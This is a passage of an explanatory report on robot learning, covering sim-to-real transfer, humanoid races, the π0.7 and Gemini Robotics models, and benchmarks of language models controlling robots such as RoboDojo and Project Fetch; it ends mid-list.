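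Randomisation usually reduces accuracy in simulation. For example, when the network that judged the cube's position from camera images was trained without randomisation, it misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulated images and by 129 degrees in real ones, which made it useless. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

Choosing the ranges is difficult because the policy fails on the robot if they are too narrow and may never learn the task if they are too wide from the start. OpenAI's main contribution was automatic domain randomisation, which starts from a single simulator with the fitted values and widens the ranges as the policy improves. Periodically, the program sets one property to the edge of its range, draws the others at random and counts how often the policy succeeds. It extends that edge if the average is above an upper threshold and pulls it back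 in if the average is below a lower one. By the end of training, the cubes ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres across and from 36 to 158 grams, and gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, compared with 9.8 on Earth.

No single fixed way of moving suits all those cubes, but the network had a memory, so it could adapt to each one during an attempt. In simulated tests, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds and later ones about 4. When the team wiped the memory partway through, the flips slowed down again and then recovered. The team also trained a small separate network to predict from the memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. After a few seconds of handling, its predictions were right more than 80% of the time.

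### Two successes in ten

Akkaya and colleagues tested each policy ten times on the same scramble, which required 17 flips and 26 quarter-turns, or 43 moves in total. No cube position needs more than 26 quarter-turns. For convenience, they started with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which is as hard as solving it.

| How the policy was trained | How it sensed the faces | Average moves completed | Got halfway | Finished |
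|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, several months | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, several months, widest ranges | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Same policy as the row above | Cameras only | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

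Getting halfway is equivalent to solving a cube that needs 15 quarter-turns, a much easier scramble. Because the hand made only ten attempts at the hardest scramble, its true success rate there could be anywhere from about 6% to 51%. The result is also consistent with small chances of failure compounding over a long task. If each of the 43 moves succeeds 96.3% of the time, the hand finishes the whole sequence in 20% of attempts.

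The team also tested transfer on an easier task, turning a plain block to a series of target positions, with a maximum score of 50 in a row. A policy with manually set ranges averaged 42.5 in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand. The best policy with automatically set ranges averaged 46.7 and 32.0. The two policies scored similarly in simulation but very differently on the real hand, so a high simulation score is weak evidence of how well a policy will work on a robot.

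Another result shows how fragile transfer can be. A policy from OpenAI's earlier block project had averaged 18.8 on the real hand. After the team modified the hand to make it last longer and changed the simulator, the same policy averaged 4.0.

The hand still managed several turns and flips with a rubber glove on, with some of its fingers tied together, or while someone poked the cube with a toy giraffe, though the team did not measure success rates under these conditions. All of this took place in one cage with one cube, and even there the hand could not finish the hardest scramble using cameras alone.

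### Humanoids that run and dance

Developers commonly train legged robots in the same way. In simulation, the policy earns reward for moving at the requested speed, staying upright and using little energy, while the program varies the ground's friction and the robot's weight and shoves the robot at random. To teach a dance, developers add a recording of a person dancing. Google Cloud engineers recorded a dancer with motion-capture cameras and transferred the movements to a digital model of their humanoid. This was difficult because a human body can move in more than 200 independent ways and their robot in only 29. They checked the results in MuJoCo, the physics software OpenAI had used for the cube. A policy can then learn to reproduce the adapted recording while keeping its balance. Developers can make a kung fu routine the same way from a recording of a martial artist.

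The half marathons in Beijing are the best-documented measure of how quickly humanoid robots have improved at running. In the first, in April 2025, 21 robots started and six finished, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026). Many of the others fell repeatedly, spun out of control or had their heads fall off. China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) reports that operators had to guide the robots throughout. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, or about 8 kilometres an hour.

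More than 100 teams took part in the second race, on 19 April 2026, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robots race past humans in Beijing half-marathon, showing rapid advances* (2026). Lightning, a robot built by the phone maker Honor, won without an operator in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, an average of 25 kilometres an hour. The human record is 57 minutes and 20 seconds. Another Honor robot finished in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but a person controlled it remotely and the scoring favoured autonomous robots. About 40% of the field ran autonomously, according to the Associated Press's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026).

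Sprinting and jumping improved just as quickly. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, the best 100-metre time fell from 21.50 seconds in 2025 to 8.64 seconds in August 2026, and the best standing long jump rose from 1.25 metres to 4.83 metres, according to *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

Better simulation is only part of the explanation. Du Xiaodi, an engineer at Honor, pointed to Lightning's 95-centimetre legs and its liquid cooling. Alan Fern, a roboticist at Oregon State University, thinks the race showed the quality of Chinese hardware manufacturing more than any scientific advance.

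### What a fast robot shows about useful work

In a half marathon, a robot's motors, joints, battery and cooling have to hold up through 21 kilometres of running, and its control policy has to keep it balanced for most of an hour. Zhou Changjiu, who heads the Asia-Pacific branch of the robot football organisation RoboCup, told Global Times that endurance will be crucial if robots go to work on farms or in remote areas. Du expects Honor to be able to use the cooling system and sturdier structure in industrial robots.

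The race showed very little about how a robot would handle the rest of a job. Lightning followed a marked course, in a lane separate from the human runners, and never had to pick anything up. Experts quoted in Nation Thailand's *China’s humanoid robots storm past runners in the Beijing race* said that large-scale factory work needs manual dexterity, perception of real surroundings and the ability to go beyond small, repetitive tasks. Fern said it was much less obvious how the ability to run would turn into productivity and profit.

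In the last stretch Lightning hit a barricade and fell, and people helped it up. A robot working alone in a warehouse at night would have stayed on the floor. Around people, stopping safely matters more than top speed. At the August games a robot ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, then lost its balance and crashed just after the finish, according to Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026).

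The relay at the same games required a little handling and coordination as well as running. Only one team completed the 4×100 metres, in 4 minutes and 11 seconds, whereas four sprints at the record pace would take about 35 seconds. A team member said that passing the baton was one of the biggest challenges, because two large robots can easily collide in a lane 2.1 metres wide.

The games also included 21 events based on jobs in places such as homes, hotels, shops and factories, which are better evidence about work than the races. Some lasted 20 to 30 minutes without a break. In the home event, robots had to tidy objects and handle clothes, respond to a new instruction partway through, and then return to the original task. Robots from Galbot, the company that relies mainly on simulated training data, won the home, restaurant and retail events. These wins are encouraging for simulation, but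 a medal only ranks a robot against the other entrants, and the winner of a weak field may still fail most of the time.

### Why walking transfers better than manipulation

The difference comes largely from contact, the forces between things that touch. A simulator has to calculate a force that keeps two objects from passing through each other and a friction force that resists sliding. In the usual model, a contact holds as long as

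|f| ≤ μN

where f is the sideways force, N is the force pressing the surfaces together and μ, the friction coefficient, depends on both materials. Above that limit the contact slips. Each possible contact is therefore open, holding or slipping, and the motion can change abruptly when it switches from one to another.

A walking robot has few contacts. If each foot counts as one contact with three possible states, there are 3² = 9 combinations to get right. Five fingertips on an object give 3⁵ = 243. A hand that turns a cube also uses its palm and the sides of its fingers, and ten possible contacts give 59,049 combinations. Not all of them can occur in practice, but if a simulator gets one change of state wrong, the rest of the movement can go in the wrong direction.

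Walking also has more room for error. If a foot needs a friction coefficient of 0.3 to avoid slipping, the robot stays up on both a simulated floor with 0.8 and a real one with 0.6. The ground doesn't move or bend much either. If the body tilts a little further than the simulator predicted, sensors measure the tilt and the policy places the next foot slightly to one side a fraction of a second later, so the robot corrects small errors at every step before they add up.

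Gripping a glass of water leaves much less room for error. Two fingers pressing from opposite sides can hold a glass of mass m only if 2μN ≥ mg, where μ is the friction coefficient, N is the force from each finger and g is gravitational acceleration. If a full glass weighs 300 grams and the friction coefficient is 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 2.9 newtons. If the glass is wet and the coefficient is 0.3, each finger needs 4.9 newtons. A policy that learned to press with 3.5 newtons in a simulator that assumes a dry glass will drop the wet one. Position errors can also make the grip too weak. If the fingertip gives way by one millimetre for every 10 newtons, an error of half a millimetre changes the grip by 5 newtons, which is more than the force needed to hold a dry glass. Goldberg adds that friction depends on microscopic features of the surface, which are extremely difficult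 to measure.

Randomisation can help with the glass, because a policy that practises on slippery glasses learns to grip all of them firmly. It helps less with soft objects. If the most slippery tomato in the range needs a grip that would damage the softest, no fixed grip works for every tomato, and the robot has to sense slipping and adjust its grip. Cloth is harder still, because the simulator has to calculate how the whole sheet bends and touches itself.

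The Rubik's cube was a favourable case in this respect. It is rigid and hard to damage, and because it rests on the palm, it often stays in the hand after a slip. Akkaya and colleagues saw the policy rearrange its grasp and try again after such slips, usually successfully.

Figure's Helix 02 shows the same difference. Figure trained one layer entirely in simulation to keep the robot balanced and coordinate its body, but relies on recordings of people to teach it chores such as folding towels.

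### Practice built from camera images

Simulators also take a long time to build. Somebody has to model each object, measure its position and set its weight and friction, which can take weeks for a single task. In 2026 Google began using Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model that also writes code, for this work. Four weeks later, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a separate model, the VLA of the same name.

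Rao (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics*, demonstrated the method on Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, fitted with an arm. The task was to throw drink cans into a bin with a foot pedal. Argon used the robot's camera views to build a simulated copy of the bin with a working pedal and lid. It practised in the simulation, including balancing on three legs while pressing the pedal with the fourth. It then had the real robot press the pedal and drop a can into the open bin. Rao says that Argon can also build such copies from first-person video of people or a sketch on paper.

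Google DeepMind researchers used a similar process to teach a humanoid, Apptronik's Apollo 2, to play cornhole, a game of throwing beanbags into a hole in a board. *AI 模型 Gemini 4 Argon 觀看影片學習 助機器人精準投擲* (何, 2026) reports that the AI model, Gemini 4 Argon, tracked the swing of a person's arm in a video of the game and converted it into movements of the robot's joints. It measured the board's position with the robot's cameras, built a simulation of the robot and the board, and practised the throw there. On the real robot, it tracked where each bag landed and shifted the release point by a few centimetres. The robot eventually landed seven throws in a row, and the whole process took hours.

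Seven in a row is a small sample, since a robot that lands 65% of its throws will manage it about one time in twenty. This run also came after the adjustments. Throwing suits a simulator unusually well, because once the bag leaves the hand only gravity and air act on it. The contact that is hard to simulate happens at release, and Argon corrected that on the real robot.

Vedder, a robotics researcher, argues in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that robots will follow the path of language models, with large-scale imitation learning first and then reinforcement learning in simulation. He thinks the remaining research problem is building those simulations from real scenes. The main gain is variety. If a model can turn a few camera images into a practice kitchen within hours, a robot could rehearse in thousands of different kitchens, whereas OpenAI's hand spent 13,000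 simulated years with one cube. Cameras capture shape and position well but do not directly measure weight, stiffness or friction. When a beanbag lands short, the error is visible and easy to correct, but if a jar lid slips under the fingers, the camera may show only that the lid did not turn.

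## Models trained on robot data: Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind

Because physical contact is hard to simulate, the companies that have taught robots to fold shirts and make coffee rely mainly on recordings of real robots. Two of the most prominent are Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind. Their models complete some of the tasks they were trained on more than 90% of the time. They can sometimes do tasks that weren't in their training data, but much less reliably.

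Nearly all the figures for these models come from the developers' own tests. Outside tests can give worse results, as when Physical Intelligence's π0.5 did poorly in the simulated kitchen described earlier.

### How π0.7 turns pictures into movements

Physical Intelligence released its first model, π0, in October 2024. Its April 2025 model, π0.5, could clean up a kitchen or bedroom it had never seen, and π0.7 followed in April 2026. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA made of two connected networks with about five billion parameters in total. The larger one is Gemma 3, a four-billion-parameter Google model that could already interpret pictures and text. The smaller one, called the action expert, has 860 million parameters and produces the movements.

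When the robot works, the two networks repeat four steps.

1. Cameras on the robot's front and wrists take pictures, and sensors read the position of every joint.
2. The larger network processes these together with a written prompt and up to six frames from the previous few seconds.
3. The action expert draws on the larger network's internal results. It starts from 50 random commands and refines them in five rounds into a movement.
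4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands while the networks compute the next batch.

Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so a batch covers one second, and the robot acts on it for half a second or less. Starting from random commands helps when a task has several good solutions. For example, a robot can grasp a cup from the left or the right, but a network that predicted the average of the two would move its gripper into the middle. A network that starts from random commands is led to one grasp or the other.

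The inputs include no sense of touch, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks considers essential to dexterity.

Training is a form of imitation learning. The training program looks for the network parameters θ that maximise

E_D [ log π_θ(a_{t:t+H} | o_{t−T:t}, C_t) ]

D is the collection of recordings, o_{t−T:t} is what the robot sensed up to moment t, a_{t:t+H} is the batch of commands that followed in the recording, and C_t is the prompt. The expression is largest when the network gives the recorded commands the highest possible probability. The recordings come from many kinds of robot in laboratories and homes. The team also added first-person video of people, and pictures and text from the web.

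### Labelling good and bad recordings

Thousands of hours of robot recordings include slow, clumsy and failed attempts, as well as several good ways of doing the same job. A network trained to copy all of them tends to blend the strategies and do none of them well. Developers usually respond by discarding the weaker recordings, which is laborious and wastes data.

Physical Intelligence kept slow and sloppy recordings and labelled them. When its π0.7 model trains on a recording of a robot peeling vegetables, the prompt gives the task and the current step, such as picking up the peeler. It also gives the recording's length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. The network learns from these labels what slow, sloppy and good attempts look like. When running the robot, the team always sets the quality to 5 and the mistake label to "false", and requests a speed faster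 than about 85% of the recordings.

Ai and colleagues tested the labels on folding T-shirts and shorts. They graded their operators' recordings by speed and fold quality, then trained separate models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% and on the whole set, each with and without labels. Adding weaker recordings kept improving the models trained with labels, but could make those trained without them worse.

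The prompt can also contain pictures of the goal. An instruction such as "open the fridge door" leaves out how to hold the handle. A separate image-generating model draws what each camera should see a few seconds later, and π0.7 acts to match those pictures. The image model was trained on web pictures and video, so it can add knowledge that is missing from the robot recordings.

The team also removed a fifth of the robot data and tested the model on short tasks it had not practised. Removing the fifth with the most varied tasks hurt performance far more than removing a random fifth, which agrees with Generalist's finding that diversity matters more than volume.

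### The Robot Olympics

In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of household challenges that he thought current methods could not handle, with bronze, silver and gold tasks in each of five events. Physical Intelligence attempted the challenges that December. The company had not chosen the tasks, and no robot had demonstrated them before, so they are a better test than most company demonstrations. Its engineers fine-tuned a model based on π0.6, the predecessor of π0.7, on less than nine hours of new data for most tasks.

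| Event | Gold-medal task | Best task the robot did | Medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full body | Go through a self-closing door with a lever handle | The gold-medal task | Gold |
| Laundry | Turn an inside-out dress shirt the right way and hang it up | Turned a sock inside out | Silver |
| Basic tool use | Use a key | The gold-medal task | Gold |
| Fingertips | Peel an orange | Used a dog-waste bag | Silver |
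| Slippery when wet | Clean a greasy pan with a sponge and water | The gold-medal task | Gold |

The robot missed the other two gold medals because of hardware limits that more data would not have overcome. Its gripper is too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and cannot peel an orange unaided. The robot did peel one with a tool, but this broke Holson's rules and the company did not count it.

The robot also made a peanut butter sandwich, only a silver-medal task in the tool event. Physical Intelligence thinks this task is harder than using a key, because the robot has to scoop the peanut butter and spread it with the right force.

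The medals show which tasks the robot could complete at least once. On average across the tasks, it succeeded in 52% of attempts and made 72% of the possible progress. The company says its policies were often inconsistent and that it had not done everything it could to raise the success rate. Holson intended the tasks for mobile robots. The company used a fixed robot for some of them, but does not expect that a mobile base would have made those tasks harder.

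In the most informative test, a control, the engineers fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model on the new task data without the pretraining on robots. That model completed none of the tasks and made 9% of the possible progress. It had learned about sandwiches from web pictures and text, but eight or nine hours of demonstrations were too few to teach it how to hold a knife. Figure's trial in 30 homes gave a similar result with human recordings in place of robot data.

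### Recap: practice after imitation

A success rate of 52% is typical of imitation alone. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) reports that demonstrations easily get a robot to succeed half of the time, but rarely every time, because small errors lead it into unfamiliar situations. To address this, the company trained π0.6 with a method named Recap, or "RL with Experience & Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies" (RL is reinforcement learning), and called the result π∗0.6.

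Recap adds two kinds of data from the robot's own work. In the first, the robot attempts the task while an expert watches and takes over by teleoperation when the robot goes wrong, so the corrections start from mistakes the policy makes. In the second, the robot works alone, and the training program uses the outcomes to judge its movements.

Judging a robot's actions is difficult because the effect of a mistake may show up only later. When the robot made espresso, for example, it sometimes struggled to push the portafilter, the handled holder for the ground coffee, into the machine, often because it had earlier picked up the holder at the wrong angle. Reinforcement learning researchers use the term "credit assignment" for the problem of finding the responsible action.

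Recap handles it with a value function, a network that looks at the current situation and predicts how many steps remain until the job is done. It expresses the answer as a negative number, so a higher value is better. The quality of a movement is then the change in value that follows it:

A = V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ)

Here V(oₜ) is the value at moment t, V(oₜ₊ₙ) is the value n moments later, and A is the advantage. Suppose the robot is about to pick up the holder and the network predicts 400 more steps, which is a value of −400. After a good grasp, the prediction might fall to 350 steps, so the value rises by 50. After a crooked grasp, the prediction might rise to 600 steps, so the value drops by 200. The training program marks the crooked grasp as bad straight away, although the holder only jams later.

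The policy then trains on all the recorded movements, good and bad, each labelled with its advantage. In use, the robot receives a prompt for high-advantage movements. π0.7's quality labels work much the same way.

Physical Intelligence tested Recap on making espresso drinks, folding varied laundry and assembling cardboard boxes. After training, π∗0.6 succeeded more than 90% of the time on each. On some of the hardest tasks, throughput (successful completions per hour) more than doubled, and failure rates fell by half or more. On espresso, practice more than doubled both the success rate and throughput, so the robot must have succeeded less than half the time before practising.

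The robot also did long runs without interruption. It made espresso drinks from 5:30 in the morning to 11:30 at night, folded 50 items of clothing it had not seen before in an unfamiliar home, and assembled and labelled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. These runs test endurance better than a short clip does. But a robot with a 90% success rate would get about six of the 59 boxes wrong, unless it noticed its mistakes and refolded the boxes, as this one sometimes did.

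Recap produced a separate specialist for each job. To combine them into one general model, Ai and colleagues included the attempts recorded during Recap training in π0.7's data. π0.7 matched the specialists' success rates on all these jobs and was faster than they were at folding laundry and building boxes. A version trained without the robots' own attempts did worse on every job. Much of π0.7's reliability therefore comes from data recorded while other models were being trained on each job.

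### An air fryer and a shirt

π0.7's tests on new tasks are more surprising. The best documented involves cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task the company had never demonstrated to the robot. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a robot that received only the overall instruction made a few false starts and did part of the job, but did not finish it. It did much better when a person coached it in words, one step at a time, with instructions such as "open the air fryer".

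After several coached attempts, the team used the coach's instructions to train a second policy that produces the next instruction itself, so the robot could do the job without a person. Across five new tasks, this policy performed about as well as the human coach. Because nobody had to teleoperate the robot, teaching a chore by coaching takes much less work than recording hours of demonstrations.

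The air fryer was not completely new to π0.7. After a long search, the team found two recordings from a home in which a robot pushes an air fryer's basket shut, along with some related data in a public collection. They also note that training data this large makes it hard to say which tasks are new. The model seems to have combined pieces of skill from different recordings, much as a language model combines facts from different texts. A robot that can do this needs far fewer demonstrations, even if nothing it does is entirely new.

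π0.7 completed several short tasks without any coaching, such as pressing down the plunger of a French press, wiping a pair of headphones and spinning a desk fan. Ai and colleagues also tested whether the model follows instructions or just repeats what was in its training data, where robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When the team asked for the reverse, older models tended to stick to the trained pattern, while π0.7 followed the instruction much more often.

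The laundry test concerned the embodiment gap. Physical Intelligence had collected most of its folding data on small, light robots with two arms. It then tested π0.7 on folding shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, which are much heavier industrial machines with less precise grippers. The company had never recorded any folding on these arms. Operators of the small robots often approach the cloth at a tilt, but π0.7 adapted to the UR5e arms by gripping it from directly above.

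For comparison, the team gave the same task to ten of its most experienced operators, who had done an average of 375 hours of teleoperation but had never folded a shirt with those arms.

| | Success rate | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 | 80% | 85.6% |
| Experienced operators | 80.6% | 90.9% |

The operators controlled the same awkward arms, so the result does not show that the robot folds as well as a person does by hand. The operators would probably also improve with an afternoon's practice, while the model cannot improve without further training. The result is still strong evidence that a skill can transfer from one robot to another, but both robots had two-fingered grippers, and transferring a skill to a five-fingered hand would be a bigger step.

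### Sometimes and almost always

Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 succeeded more than 90% of the time on many of the tasks in its training data, and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. Generalist's robots also did better on practised jobs, succeeding 99% of the time, compared with 59% on tasks they had seen demonstrated once.

The lower figures are the more impressive as research, since most earlier robot models could not do new tasks at all, but for an owner they would mean frequent failures. A robot with an 80% success rate would fold ten shirts in a row without a failure about 11% of the time. At 90% it would do so 35% of the time, and at 99% about 90%. A household robot doing ten chores a day would fail about once a day at 90%, and two to four times a day at π0.7's rates for new tasks.

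Practice can make a robot dependable at a new task, as Recap showed with espresso, but it takes many attempts, an expert to correct the robot, and a person to put the cups or boxes back. A company can afford this for a job that a robot will repeat thousands of times. It would be much harder to afford for each of the hundreds of small chores in a home, and Physical Intelligence's first commercial uses are single, repetitive jobs.

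### Folding and packing for customers

*The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) contains accounts by two companies that run π0.6 on their own robots. Weave builds laundry-folding robots, one of which works in a San Francisco laundromat. Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses. Each company fine-tuned the model for its own task and employs people who take over remotely when a robot gets stuck.

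Ultra reports that one robot packed orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. Weave defines autonomy as the share of total working time in which no person is in control. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) cites Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, as saying that the laundry robot ran autonomously 92% of the time and the packing robot handled 165 items an hour.

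If Ultra measures autonomy as Weave does, a person controlled the packing robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. For the laundry robot, at 92% autonomy, it would be about 38 minutes. One remote operator could then look after at most 27 packing robots or 12 laundry robots, and fewer in practice, because two robots will sometimes need help at once. This saves labour, but the service still depends on people. Autonomy also differs from success rate, since an order that an operator corrects still reaches the customer correctly packed.

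When Physical Intelligence added recordings from its partner Weave to the model's pretraining, repeated missed grasps fell by 42% per load of laundry and interventions fell by half. Ultra also uses its interventions to train the next version of the model.

This is the cycle Goldberg recommends. Weave and Ultra have also found a way to sell half-finished robots, at least to businesses, by using remote staff to make up for what the robots cannot yet do. Galbot's Wang had objected that nobody can sell such a robot. The evidence comes from companies with robots to sell, and neither has published results for a second kind of work.

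In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a test version of a service that lets outside developers run its models on their own robots. Developers can upload data and fine-tune a model for their own task, so the company does not assume its models will do every task well enough without further training.

### Gemini Robotics 2 and 2.5

Google DeepMind also separates planning from movement. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces a VLA to move the robot and a second model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, to plan the steps, follow progress and talk to people. The planning model can also bring the robot to a safe stop when someone comes too close.

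The July 2026 VLA was Google's first to control a whole humanoid. In one demonstration, Apptronik's Apollo 2 walked to a table, picked up a watering can and put it in a bin on a low shelf. Parada acknowledges that the robots still move too slowly. A smaller version, which runs on the robot's own computer, can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples.

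Finger control was Gemini Robotics 2's weak point. *Gemini Robotics 2*, an analysis of Google's charts by the software company eesel AI, notes that a robot with a two-fingered gripper succeeded 89.6% of the time at precise insertion, while one with a five-fingered hand succeeded 40% of the time at a task with a ziplock bag. The tasks differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but Google writes in a caption that multi-finger manipulation "remains challenging". Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*, also reported that dexterity still lagged behind.

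Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November. According to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Google tested it in its own laboratories on more than 200 real tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids with a pipette. Success rates rose by 30% to 100% over the previous model, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster.

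Those percentages are relative, so a 100% rise could mean the success rate went from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%. The results for individual tasks are easier to interpret, and 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists three of the larger gains.

| Task | Previous model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging cup and put it on the table | 29% | 75% |
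| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |

This is fast progress for a few months, but the robot still failed to move the cup one time in four and failed at sweeping nearly half the time. Sweeping is hard because the robot has to push loose scraps with a tool while keeping the dustpan in place, and the scraps scatter differently each time. Google's best-known figure, a 96% success rate in a trial at Mercedes-Benz, comes from a much narrower task, in which a humanoid picked metal brackets out of bins and put them in order.

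## Language models given a robot to control

Unlike the models that Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind trained on recordings of robots, general-purpose language models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-6 learned mainly from text, code and pictures. Giving one of these language models a robot to control is therefore the most direct test of whether progress in digital AI carries over to physical work. The results depend heavily on how much of the movement other software handles. With good supporting software, a general-purpose model now has the top score on a major simulated test of robot manipulation, but it works slowly and does worst on tasks that need precise contact.

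### A robot dog and a beach ball

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an experiment from August of that year in which eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, split into two teams and tried to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. The team allowed to use Claude finished seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it finished six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot's camera and its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, because some of the instructions online were wrong. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself.

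In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands. Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes and 35 seconds over the four tasks that both human teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it. Opus 4.7 also wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude.

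It still could not fetch the ball. Its program moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the start, but with too little control to get it there. People using a handheld controller had managed this after some practice by watching the ball drift and adjusting the next nudge. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the robot was physically capable of it.

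The tasks Opus 4.7 finished so quickly were programming tasks, and the manufacturer's software kept the dog on its feet throughout. The experiment is good evidence that AI can now do much of the work of setting up a robot, but it provides little evidence about whether a language model can control movement.

### From motor forces to spoken commands

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) varied how directly a language model controlled a robot's body. At the lowest level, the model set the force of each motor. At the next, it wrote a program to set those forces, or trained a policy by reinforcement learning. At the highest, it sent commands such as a walking speed and direction to a policy that somebody else had already trained.

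Language models did badly at low-level control. None got a simulated humanoid with 29 joints to stand up from the floor. On a simpler four-legged robot, programs written by the best models kept it balanced for nearly two seconds. With a ready-made walking policy, the same kind of robot could find a marked table or get through a simple maze. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 54 out of 100 across eleven navigation tasks.

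The team also asked several models to walk a real robot dog once around the office corridors. All failed, usually because they lost track of whether the robot had already turned a corner. In another test, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mistook the target table's reflection in a glass door for the table itself and sent the robot towards the glass until someone stopped it.

In the manipulation tests, the models controlled a simulated arm in LIBERO, a set of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. They chose each small movement of the gripper and completed between 0 and 5.5% of the tasks. Much of the difficulty was in measuring where things were. When Mythos Preview could place a cursor on the camera image and read off the distance to that point, its success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32%.

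Berman and colleagues then paired each language model with MolmoAct, a VLA that proposed every movement. The language model could accept, change or replace each proposal. On the 40 standard tasks, every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone, because the language models overrode good proposals. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete alone, Mythos Preview completed a significant share.

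### The RoboDojo test

Comparing general-purpose models with trained robot policies requires giving both the same tasks. *RoboDojo* has 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot and 18 real ones, six for each of three types of two-armed robot. The simulated tasks cover five kinds of ability. The organisers supply 100 recorded demonstrations per task for training in four of them, but none for the fifth, "open", which tests whether a policy can apply familiar skills to new instructions.

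A policy attempts each simulated task 50 times, or 2,100 attempts in all, and receives a success rate and a Score from 0 to 100 that includes partial progress. The overall figure is the average of the five kinds of ability:

S = (1/5) Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ sᵢ

Here sᵢ is the result on task i, and nₖ is the number of tasks of kind k. Because the five kinds count equally, each of the six memory tasks has twice the weight of each of the twelve generalisation tasks. On the real robots, a policy gets ten attempts per task, and three people grade the recordings without knowing which policy they are watching.

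*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a September test of GPT-6 Astra on the simulated tasks. Astra used the camera images to choose where each gripper should go next, and ordinary software worked out the joint movements. No robot-trained policy was involved. Astra had the highest overall result, ahead of all 40 trained policies then on the public leaderboard. The table compares its success rates with those of DM0.5, the best of the trained policies.

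| Kind of ability | Tasks | What it tests | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 12 | Coping with new lighting, clutter and objects | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 6 | Acting on something seen earlier | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Precision | 8 | Fine work, such as putting tubes into narrow holes | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Long-horizon | 8 | Finishing many steps in order | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Open | 8 | Following instructions with no demonstrations | 31.0% | 2.1% |
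| Overall | 42 | | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra's lead comes entirely from generalisation and open tasks. It solved an equation by arranging objects in 40% of attempts, while no trained policy ever solved it. In a task based on mahjong, Astra could pick out the correct tile but never completed the task, while the best trained policy succeeded 90% of the time. When building a tower, Astra knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next one.

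The comparison was not quite equal, because Astra received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the trained policies did not. The result also does not apply to language models in general. With the same software, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% of attempts and the Chinese model DeepSeek-Flash in 1.9%. Zhang and colleagues also ran Astra on physical robots, where some of its movements damaged equipment.

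### Look, move, check, try again

A language model controls a robot through software that developers call a harness, which passes it camera images, offers it tools for measuring and moving, and reports what happened. In *Auriga Technical Report*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) first measured how much a better harness could improve results by giving Astra a command that moved objects in the simulation without using the arm. Astra still had to decide what to move and where, and it succeeded in 76.2% of attempts, compared with 22.5% when it had to use the arm through the basic software from Zhang's test. Most of its failures therefore came from carrying out the movement, often because the gripper missed by a few millimetres or hit the rim of a container.

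Auriga, the harness they built, works in a loop.

1. The model looks at images from three cameras, and separate vision software estimates each object's position in three dimensions.
2. The model writes down a plan, what it is unsure of, and what it would expect to see if the plan were working.
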